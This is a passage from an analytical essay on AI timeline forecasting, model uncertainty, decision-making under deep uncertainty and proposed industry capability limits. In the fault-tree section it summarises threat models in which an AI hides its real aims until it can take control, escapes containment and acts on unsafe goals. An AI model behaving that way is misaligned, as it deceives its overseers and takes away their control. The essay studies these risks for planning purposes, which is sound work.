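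Most of the nine models assume an answer to the dispute between the first two camps. Models that extend a trend in effective compute or time horizons assume that current methods will keep working. Sarma and colleagues expect the best evidence to come from training runs costing $10 billion or more. They would look at whether the resulting systems can handle unfamiliar problems, rather than at test scores, which both camps expect to keep rising.

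Among people who trust today's methods, the date depends largely on how long the inputs keep growing. Thomas Kwa of METR thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless somebody deliberately slows progress or it hits a wall, meaning that growth in computation and staff slows around 2030, no better architecture appears, and companies find nothing new worth scaling up. In Kwa's own model, a date after 2036 requires both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns to software research. These conditions are useful for judging late forecasts, but only those from models that share Kwa's premise that effective compute determines how much research AI can automate.

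An early date doesn't imply a sudden takeoff. Sarma and colleagues describe one view in which superintelligence arrives a decade or more after AI that can do all AI research, because AI can do little to get the hardware, data or theory it needs sooner. Bostrom and Christiano also define takeoff speed differently. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months to years, and slow if it lasts decades or longer. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years (about 19% growth a year) before it first doubles in one year. If an AI company went from human-level AI to superintelligence in 18 months without releasing anything, the takeoff would be moderate by Bostrom's definition. It could still be fast by Christiano's if world output then doubled in one year without first doubling over four.

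The models' takeoff predictions differ mainly because of their assumptions about whether r is above 1, whether AI researchers can make do with a limited number of experiments, how short an improvement round can get, and how much more capability it takes to go from automating some research to automating all of it. Changing one of these assumptions can reverse the result, as it did when Ho and Whitfill accounted for the need for experiments.

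### Forecasts with the same sources

The forecasting methods aren't very independent, which weakens Sarma and colleagues' argument that the shift towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears across independent methods. The trend extrapolations are based on time horizons, which also set the coding requirement in the original AI Futures Model. In April 2026, new time-horizon data helped move the AI Futures Project's forecasts to earlier dates. Davidson used Cotra's anchors in both of his models, and Li and colleagues took their growth exponent from Chan and colleagues. An error in one of these inputs would affect several forecasts.

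Kwa's model uses a simplified form of the AI Futures Model's equations, and its inputs are, in Kwa's words, "basically educated guesses" from other models and from asking around. Its median of 2032 for 99% automation shows that the larger model's conclusions still hold when its equations are simplified, but it isn't independent evidence for them.

Opinions and investments overlap with the models as well. The AI Futures Project gives some weight to AI company researchers who expect automated research soon, and those researchers can read its forecasts. Big technology companies were spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure, but this isn't fully independent evidence for early AGI. The companies that invest the most often make the boldest predictions too, and their spending is an input to the models based on computation.

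By the formula for correlated forecasters given earlier, nine models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two independent ones.

### Unknown numbers and wrong equations

Parameter uncertainty means not knowing the right numbers to put into a model. For example, the 90% interval for r in language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21. Forecasters usually deal with this by running the model thousands of times with different values. But if one input largely determines the results, they may still persuade few people. Sarma and colleagues note that estimates of the brain's computing capacity differ by orders of magnitude, and that people who start with different views about it may not be persuaded by the rest of the calculation.

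Structural uncertainty means not knowing which model is right, and it remains however many input values you try. Roodman's equation has no term for AI, so none of its simulations shows what AI would do. Sandberg describes a model by Rein Taagepera that links population, technology and natural resources. Growth in this model starts out hyperbolic, but what follows depends on which limit arrives first. If resources run short, population levels off and probably falls. If population gets large while resources remain, growth becomes doubly exponential, which is faster than any ordinary exponential. Someone who fitted a hyperbola to the early data couldn't tell which would follow.

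The value of a single parameter can also contain a structural assumption that is easy to miss. For example, the parameter that Kwa criticised in the AI Futures Model in effect determines whether time horizons grow exponentially or faster than exponentially.

The standard treatment of this problem comes from outside AI. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

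P(event) = P(event if sound) × P(sound) + P(event if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a safety report puts the risk of a disaster at 10^−9. If the report has a 0.1% chance of containing a serious flaw, and the disaster would have a 0.1% chance in that case, the total risk is just over 10^−6, almost all of it from the possibility that the report is wrong. A 0.1% chance of a flaw is probably too low, since Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones.

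By the same formula, Roodman's 1 in 10^69 chance that economic growth never explodes is far too low. If there is a 1% chance that his equation is badly wrong, and a 50% chance of no explosion in that case, the probability of no explosion is about 1 in 200.

Ord and colleagues say the correction hardly matters for moderate probabilities, where it might change 10% to 10.001%. This is true when flaws are rare, but AI forecasts go wrong much more often. With Kokotajlo's inputs, the AI Futures Model gave a probability of under 4% to the research speed-up that METR's evidence pointed to in November 2026. A forecaster who thought the model had a 30% chance of being seriously wrong, and that the speed-up had a 25% chance in that case, would have put the overall probability of the speed-up at 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 25%, or about 10%.

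An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. The Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 was a modelling failure. The designers understood the relevant physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, so they predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a failure of theory, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The first *AI 2027* timelines model had both a calculation error (a bug) and a modelling error (it assumed that ideas never get harder to find). If effective compute turned out to be a poor guide to ability, that would be a failure of theory, and most of the nine models would share it.

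An argument is sound only if its theory, model and calculations are all right, so the chances of getting each one right multiply. Someone who is 90% confident in the theory, 70% confident in the model given the theory, and 95% confident in the calculations should put only about 60% on the whole argument being sound.

Brendan Halstead made a rough correction of this kind in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was overconfident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. This is equivalent to giving the model 80% of the weight and giving the rest to an alternative with a 20% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2035. Lifland also moved his dates later, partly because doing so had worked before. The first model's date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, while he had said 2030, which he now thinks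 looks more accurate.

Moving a 90% probability towards the middle is sensible. But an unknown mistake can also make a forecast too late, as the November evidence suggests, so a full correction would add some probability to very early dates too.

Separate arguments help most when each still works if the others fail. Ord and colleagues praise an analysis of whether the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, could create dangerous black holes. Physicists expected any such black holes to evaporate. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, and then natural cosmic rays would already have produced equally dangerous ones. If both arguments failed, black holes that could quickly consume the Earth would also have destroyed dense old stars that astronomers can still see. Several AI forecasts based on the same time horizons lack this safeguard, because a flaw in the time horizons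 could undermine them all.

### Mixing models and changing the weights

A mixture allows for structural uncertainty by giving each model a weight. Suppose three models give a 50%, 10% and 2% chance that AGI arrives by a certain date, and a forecaster gives them weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The combined probability is

0.4 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 24.4%

The first model contributes 20 of those 24.4 points. Changing the third model's estimate from 2% to 4% would therefore barely affect the total, whereas moving 0.1 of weight from the third model to the first would add almost five points.

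The weights should change as events unfold. The probability that the date passes without AGI is 50%, 90% and 98% under the three models. If that happens, multiplying these probabilities by the old weights gives 0.20, 0.36 and 0.196, and dividing by their sum lowers the first model's weight from 40% to 26%. The first model remains a serious possibility because it gave AGI only an even chance of arriving by then.

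A surprising event changes the weights more than an expected one. If two models have equal weight, and one gave an event a 4% chance and the other 20%, their weights after the event happens are in the ratio 4 to 20, so the first model keeps only one sixth of the total. The new weights depend on the ratio of the two probabilities. If the second model had given the event only a 0.4% chance, the first model's share would have risen to 91%.

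In November, Lifland and colleagues kept their model, although it had given the new evidence a low probability, and filtered its simulations by discarding those that didn't match that evidence. Filtering is the right way to update the inputs within one model, but it doesn't test whether another model gave the evidence a higher probability. The share of simulations that survive is evidence about the model, and a forecaster who looks only at the survivors ignores it. Suppose, in the 4% and 20% example, that the surviving simulations put the chance of superintelligence by some date at 80% in the first model and 30% in the second. Filtering the first model alone gives 80%, while filtering both and reweighting them by the share that survived gives 38%.

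Lifland and colleagues compared the filtered result with several simpler methods, which guards against some of this danger. It is also hard to find a rival model that did better. Kwa's simpler model could hardly produce such a large speed-up even with its most aggressive inputs, so the AI Futures Model would probably have received more weight in a direct comparison.

The evidence may also be uncertain. Tadepalli, for example, doubts that AI caused most of the speed-up at Anthropic. If the event in the two-model example has only a 50% chance of being real, the first model's weight should fall to about 36%, halfway between its weight if the event happened (one sixth) and its weight if it didn't (55%).

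More evidence can widen a forecast. In a reply on its blog, the AI Futures Project said it expected another year of data to reduce its uncertainty on average. But if that data made an Automated Coder look further away, the remaining probability would spread over more years, and the forecasters could end up less certain.

### How much detail is useful?

Kwa prefers eight parameters to 33 because complex models are harder to understand and more likely to fit noise in the data. But a simple model can look clear while leaving out much of the uncertainty, as Cotra's did by using single values for trends that turned out to matter a great deal.

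Every extra step is another chance for error. An analysis of a different collider risk needed about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that the argument fails somewhere, and a 1% chance at each step would raise that to 26%. The higher error rate seems closer to the situation of AI forecasters, who often have to guess at things of a kind physicists can measure. Extra detail is worth adding when somebody can check it separately, as companies could with the length of a training run.

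Tests on past data can help choose between models, but they are least useful for the models that matter most. Roodman could test an equation against centuries of world output, but there is no such record for AI that speeds up research. Ord and colleagues suggest testing theories of rare disasters on smaller, more common ones. Researchers can similarly test models of AI growth on their forecasts of next year's time horizons.

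Such a test can only separate models that give the result different probabilities. If both models in the earlier example had given the event a 20% chance, their weights would not have changed. For the same reason, the survey forecasts of 2025 test scores couldn't separate early from late dates for AGI.

### Rival experts in one fault tree

Risk analysts have also represented disagreement about superintelligence by breaking it into parts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) explains that the nuclear industry developed fault trees to trace a failure back to its causes, and that event trees start from one event and follow what might happen next.

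Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree with six conditions that must all hold for a catastrophe:

- AI that improves itself can reach superintelligence.
- Somebody builds such an AI.
- Attempts to contain it fail.
- People fail to give it safe goals.
- It doesn't develop safe goals by itself.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

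They assigned no probabilities because many of the values were too uncertain. In some places they didn't know how to connect the parts of the model, so they drew gates labelled "AND/OR?". Suppose two safety measures have independent failure chances of 20% and 30%. If either measure alone is enough for safety, harm requires both to fail, and the risk is 6%. If safety needs both, one failure is enough, and the risk is 44%. Someone who thinks the two structures are equally likely should estimate the risk at 25%. Better estimates of the 20% and 30% would do little to reduce this structural uncertainty.

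*Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) assigns numbers to three of the conditions to compare the views of Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Bostrom warns that an AI might hide its real aims until it was strong enough to take control. Goertzel expects a weaker AI to reveal its aims first. They also disagree about how hard it is to teach AI human values, and about whether an AI would keep its original goals or move towards values that all advanced minds share.

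| Condition | Probability on Bostrom's view | On Goertzel's view | Weight given to Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| People fail to give AI safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| AI doesn't develop safe goals by itself | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Baum and colleagues inferred these probabilities from Bostrom's and Goertzel's writings and chose the weights themselves. Multiplying down the columns gives a 51% chance of catastrophe on Bostrom's view and 10% on Goertzel's. Averaging each row with their weights and then multiplying gives 25%, and equal weights give 26%.

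The order of averaging affects the result. If you average the two final answers instead of each row, equal weights give 31%. Averaging row by row treats the questions as independent, so Bostrom can be right about containment and Goertzel about values. Averaging the final answers assumes that one of them is right about everything. Forecasters of AI timelines face the same choice between combining the inputs of rival models and combining their results.

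The figures are only illustrations. Baum and colleagues set the other three conditions to certainty for convenience, and they warn that some of their estimates could be wrong by orders of magnitude. An arrival forecast would enter the tree as the chance that somebody builds the AI. With the 24.4% from the earlier mixture, the 25% risk would fall to about 6% by that date. This calculation assumes that the date doesn't affect the other conditions, which Barrett and Baum doubt. An earlier AI might improve more slowly and be easier to contain, but people would have less time to make its goals safe.

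The tree is more useful for showing where a policy could backfire. Cutting an AI off from the outside world should make containment more likely to succeed, but it might stop the AI from learning human values. If isolation lowered the chance of containment failure from 0.51 to 0.40 and raised the chance of unsafe goals from 0.55 to 0.70, the total risk would barely change. Baum and colleagues think more detail is better at this early stage because it lets people judge one part at a time, which is nearly the opposite of Kwa's advice.

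### Should anyone average the models?

An average of the models' forecasts depends on which models people happen to have built, so it can change even when nothing about AI has. Suppose four versions of a model based on computation give a 50% chance of AGI by some date, and one economic model gives 5%. The simple average is 41%, but if the four versions are counted as one model, it falls to 27.5%.

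Averaging forecasts can also produce a date that nobody expects. If one model implies AGI within three years and another implies it is decades away, a date halfway between them may be less likely than either. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the views of technological change behind the forecasts instead of averaging them. Sandberg similarly argues that a model's predictions may matter less than how those predictions change when the model's assumptions change.

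These are good reasons to distrust a single date, especially one produced by averaging medians. They are weaker objections to a mixture that keeps the whole distribution, which would show two separate peaks in the three-year example. Someone who refuses to assign weights and then plans around a favourite model has in effect given it a weight of 100%. Publishing the separate forecasts next to the mixture lets readers apply their own weights. People who can't agree on any weights need a different way to choose what to do.

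## Making decisions when the probabilities are disputed

Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion within three years above 50%, and Erdil puts it at 10 to 20%. A government that has to set this year's safety budget can't wait for them to agree. Policy analysts call this deep uncertainty. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) defines it as a situation where analysts don't know, or the parties to a decision can't agree on, at least one of three things: the right model, the probabilities of its uncertain inputs, or how to value the possible outcomes.

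AI forecasting involves all three. The models in the earlier sections make different assumptions about what drives growth, and estimates of their inputs vary widely. People also want different things. Someone who hopes AI will cure diseases may count each year of delay as a loss, while someone who fears losing control of AI may count it as a gain.

The usual way to make a decision is to settle the probabilities first, then choose the action with the best average result. This method can't be used when people can't agree on the probabilities. Lempert and colleagues instead start with a possible plan and look for the futures in which it would fail.

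### Robust decision making

In robust decision making, planners first list the actions they could take, the uncertainties they can't control, the models that connect actions to results, and the measures they will use to judge those results. A computer then runs each plan through hundreds to millions of scenarios with different assumptions, and nobody has to say how likely any scenario is.

Next, analysts search the results for the conditions that distinguish a plan's failures from its successes. They revise the plan to deal with those conditions and test it again. They stop when the only failures left are ones the planners can accept or can't prevent.

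Suppose a government plans to start building a safeguard once AI can do all AI research, and the work takes 18 months. It wants to finish before AI progress becomes ten times as fast. In the software-feedback model, progress reaches that speed in 25 months if r is 1.26, 17 months if r is 1.39 and nine months if r is 1.89. The plan therefore fails if r is above about 1.37. Published central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, so the plan needs revising. The government could start earlier or find a way to build the safeguard in nine months. It can conclude this without deciding which value of r is right or in what year AI will take over the research.

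A robust plan performs reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible scenarios, though it may not be the best plan in any of them. Lempert and colleagues tested a method for finding such plans on global sustainable development, with RAND experts standing in for people on different sides of the debate. No fixed plan was robust, so they turned to plans that change as new information arrives.

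### A regret table

One way to compare plans is by regret, which is how much worse a plan turns out than the best available plan for the same future. The next table gives invented losses for three plans under each of three possible arrival dates for AI that would be dangerous without safeguards, with the regret in brackets.

| Plan | Arrival in 2028 | Arrival in 2035 | Arrival in 2050 | Largest regret |
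|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | 20 (0) | 25 (10) | 30 (18) | 18 |
| Wait for a trigger | 60 (40) | 15 (0) | 12 (0) | 40 |
| Do nothing | 100 (80) | 90 (75) | 70 (58) | 80 |

Preparing now leads to larger losses if AI arrives late, because the preparations need maintaining for longer. Waiting for the trigger before preparing leads to small losses if AI arrives late, but if AI arrives in 2028, the trigger leaves too little time to prepare. Doing nothing is worse than waiting in every case, so anyone who accepts these loss estimates can reject doing nothing without knowing any probabilities.

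Preparing now has the smallest maximum regret, 18. A planner who wants to avoid the largest possible mistake would choose it.

A planner who is willing to use probabilities can ask how likely 2028 has to be. Let p be the chance of arrival in 2028, and suppose the two later dates are equally likely. The expected losses are

prepare now: 20p + 27.5(1 − p)

wait for a trigger: 60p + 13.5(1 − p)

The expected losses of preparing now and waiting are equal when 40p = 14(1 − p), which gives p = 14/54, or about 26%. If p is higher, preparing now has the lower expected loss. Two people who put p at 30% and 90% would therefore both choose to prepare now, so they don't need to settle their disagreement first.

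If we treat their three-year forecasts as chances of arrival in 2028, Kokotajlo's 50% is above the 26% line and Erdil's 15% is below it. At 50%, waiting has an expected loss 13 points higher than preparing, while at 15%, preparing has an expected loss about 6 points higher than waiting. Someone with Erdil's view would therefore give up less by agreeing to prepare than someone with Kokotajlo's view would by agreeing to wait.

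They might do better with a revised plan. Some preparations, such as training inspectors or passing laws, take years, while others can start quickly. Suppose a fourth plan starts the slow work now and the rest only when a trigger is met, and its losses are 30, 18 and 17. Its largest regret is only 10. It also has the lowest expected loss of the four plans if the chance of arrival in 2028 is between 12% and 50%, which covers most of the gap between Erdil's and Kokotajlo's estimates. The main purpose of the revision step is to find plans like this.

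The arrival date is fixed in the table, but a plan that slows AI development would change it. Sarma and colleagues, in their review for RAND, say forecasts would be more useful if they were conditional, with separate estimates for different policies. (Language models did the primary drafting of the review, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it.) An official who knows only that some event has a 20% chance of happening can infer little about whether a particular policy would raise or lower that chance.

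### Is it wise to plan for the worst?

Sarma and colleagues set out the case for giving early arrival extra weight. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies may deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards, and governments may improvise rules in a panic. If people prepare early and it doesn't arrive until 2050, their work will still have produced trained staff and better ways to test and monitor AI.

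There is also a case against acting on speculative scenarios. Money spent on them isn't available for present problems or useful applications of AI, and fear of a bad enough catastrophe can justify almost any amount of spending. Badly designed rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, hold back open-source development and get in the way of defensive uses of AI. These losses are easy to underestimate because nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued.

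Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare urgently, but add that officials could abuse the powers involved. For instance, a government might use a badly written rule to slow down every AI company except the one it favours.

The regret table has the weakness these critics describe, because choosing the smallest maximum regret ignores probability. If the chance of arrival in 2028 were one in a million, preparing now would still have the smallest maximum regret, although its expected loss would be about twice that of waiting.

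The answer also depends on which futures are included. Suppose we add one in which dangerous AI never arrives, with losses of 50 for preparing now (decades of upkeep and lost innovation), 5 for waiting and 0 for doing nothing. The largest regret from preparing now rises from 18 to 50, while the largest from waiting stays at 40, so waiting becomes the best choice by this method. Leaving that future out amounted to giving it a probability of zero, so a method that avoids probabilities can still depend on them through the choice of scenarios.

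The critics are right that the largest possible regret is a poor guide on its own. Robust decision making has less of this problem because it looks for plans that do well across many scenarios, not just in the worst one. The mixed plan, for example, would still have the smallest maximum regret if its loss in the new future were 15. With the losses in the original table, expected loss also favors preparing now for anyone who puts the chance of early arrival above 26%.

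### Actions that don't depend on the date

Sarma and colleagues try to avoid choosing between the two cases by recommending that people start with actions that are useful whether AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through some entirely new method. For governments, these include hiring technical experts, testing AI systems, tracking trends in capability and setting up forums for international coordination; for AI companies, they include safety research.

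Other actions make sense only on certain timelines. The case for strict near-term safety requirements depends on AI arriving soon, while the case for a wait-and-see approach to jobs depends on it not arriving soon. According to the review, officials should state such assumptions openly and say when they will reconsider them.

It also recommends different timing for different policies:

| Policy area | When to act |
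|---|---|
| Security and safety | When AI demonstrates a dangerous capability, assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines |
| Research, infrastructure and training | Continuously, whatever the forecast |
| Jobs and wages | When economic effects appear, using systems built in advance |

The first row matters because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists, even if nobody outside the company can use it. The last row assumes that workers lose their jobs over years. If AI automated a large share of office work within months, there might be no comparable jobs to retrain for.

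Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the preparations they recommend might not be finished in time if the shortest forecasts, such as AI company leaders' predictions for the next few years, are right. They suggest starting immediately with whatever can be done fastest.

### Plans with triggers

An adaptive plan combines actions to take now with later actions that depend on what happens. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) explains how this works for flood protection in the Netherlands. Planners choose signposts to monitor, such as sea level, and set a critical value for each at which the next action should start.

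Planners work backwards to find when they must decide. If a sea wall will be too low in 2050 and a replacement takes 15 years to study, design and build, the decision must be made by 2035. The signpost that prompts the decision has to be clear before then, so one that becomes clear only in 2045 is useless for this purpose, however accurate it is.

Haasnoot and colleagues distinguish signposts that measure the causes of change, such as rising seas, from those that measure its effects, such as flood damage. Causes often give an earlier and clearer signal, but effects may be more convincing to the people who have to act. In AI, the share of research that AI performs is a cause of faster progress, while lost jobs are an effect. An official who waits for unemployment figures will have much stronger evidence but far less time to respond.

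Sarma and colleagues propose rethinking long timelines if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. The second condition may be met soon. The share of Anthropic's research done with only high-level supervision was 26% in August 2026. If it kept rising by five percentage points a month, it would pass 50% in January 2027, although Anthropic's measure may not match RAND's.

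Reaching one of these triggers should prompt a reassessment, not an automatic response. Sarma and colleagues warn against treating them as "trip wires", since AI has already passed professional examinations and scored near the maximum on difficult benchmarks without any dramatic change in policy. When AI reaches a threshold, officials argue about what it means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully predict.

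That is a realistic account of how governments behave, but if officials begin discussing their response only after the trigger, the discussion uses up part of the time available to prepare. Chan and colleagues recommend making preparations in advance and activating them as evidence emerges. They point out that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish.

### When the trigger comes too late

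Accelerating growth makes any fixed trigger less useful. Suppose AI capability has to double ten times before it becomes dangerous, the next doubling takes four months, and planners set their trigger after five doublings. If every doubling took four months, they would have 20 months to act after reaching the trigger. With accelerating growth, they would have less time.

| | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 20% shorter |
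|---|---|---|
| Months from now to the trigger | 20 | 13.4 |
| Months from the trigger to dangerous capability | 20 | 4.4 |

A safeguard that takes 18 months would be ready two months early if the doubling time stayed constant, but more than a year late if growth accelerated. Acceleration brings the trigger forward by only six and a half months, but it cuts the time left after the trigger by more than three quarters.

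Moving the trigger earlier does not always get the safeguard ready in time. In the accelerating case, all ten doublings take just under 18 months, so the safeguard would be slightly late even if work began today.

Planners also may not know which column describes their situation. Li and colleagues calculated that even an ideal observer can need most of the time before an explosion to recognise the acceleration. They allowed the observer an error rate of only 5%, which is sensible for a scientific finding but can be much too strict for a decision. Given the losses in the first regret table, a planner should start preparing once early arrival looks more than 26% likely. A planner who acts at that threshold will often prepare too soon, but the table already includes the losses from doing so.

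Defences can also take longer to build than threats. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI might speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient. In cybersecurity, by contrast, attack and defence might both move at the speed of AI.

### Anthropic's threshold

AI companies have already tried to use triggers. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for when AI-assisted research doubles the pace of improvement in AI capabilities. Anthropic has said it originally thought that reaching one of its capability thresholds could be an important moment for the whole industry. It would adopt safeguards itself and use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act as well.

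On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold for faster progress. An earlier version had said only that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing the announcement on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed from current models.

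A day before the announcement, Anthropic wrote in its safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain about this assessment. Zinner points out that the two statements seem to conflict but can both be true, because the report is about a single model and the announcement is about where the company's research is heading.

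The outside evidence was similarly close to the threshold. The AI Futures Project had estimated from METR's findings that the speed-up due to AI was about 1.7-fold, and Tadepalli thought it was smaller.

Acting on expected models is a reasonable way to keep a threshold from triggering too late. If Anthropic had waited until a finished model clearly doubled the pace of research, that model could already have been helping to build its successor. But a threshold based on expectations is much harder for outsiders to check, because they would need to see the forecast and the data behind it. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company also decides for itself whether it has met the threshold. A prospectus is an awkward place to announce the result because investors may regard fast progress as good news.

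### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI's leaders have proposed a trigger that would stop development. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, suggested "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would agree not to cross the first limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. They would then set further limits in the same way. (Pachocki is also one of the co-authors of *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, which lists limits on how much capabilities can rise in a given period among the options for governments.)

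Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made a broader proposal. They want AI companies to cap how far superintelligence can surpass people, and to have safeguards in place before raising the cap (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Under their proposal, the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Altman and Brockman argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding.

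Such a limit could solve the problem of late triggers. Under an ordinary adaptive plan, capability keeps rising while people build the safeguard. Pachocki's plan would hold capability back until the safeguard was ready, so a safeguard that took twice as long as expected would delay AI instead of arriving too late. This works only if every leading developer complies and the chosen measure rises and falls with the danger.

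The main measure would be pretraining loss. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when OpenAI's loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. Crossing that range would take about 11 months at the pace of 2022 to early 2026, but about seven weeks at the pace OpenAI has reported since February 2026. Developers would therefore have to agree on the limit well before anyone approached it.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December with his company's own figures and an offer to collaborate, but he objected to using pretraining loss as the measure. It misses much of what makes a model capable because it leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan argued that if companies agreed to limit only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. He also thought the measure would be easy to game. For example, a company could leave some code out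 of pretraining, which would make the model's score on code look worse, and teach it that code later.

Comparing models from different companies is also difficult. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, LessWrong, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same 100 words equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one divides the words into 130 tokens and the other into 170, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.59. A minimum loss of 0.70 per token would stop the second model and allow the first, although neither predicts the text better.

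Measuring loss per character would remove that difference if every company used the same text. The text would also have to be secret so that companies couldn't train on it. OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own private code, which prevents such cheating but means their scores can't be compared directly. An outside evaluator could keep one secret set of text and test every model on it.

Kaplan's objection about reinforcement learning is harder to answer, because better measurements of pretraining would not capture what happens afterwards. The objection is strong against a limit based on pretraining loss alone, but weaker against Pachocki's wording, which includes "other measurements" that could cover capability tests and the computation used for reinforcement learning. Companies would have to negotiate each added measure, and they would still have to agree on what counts as good enough monitoring.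 Chan and colleagues recommend developing ways to verify such agreements before anyone signs one, because each company would be under pressure to race ahead.
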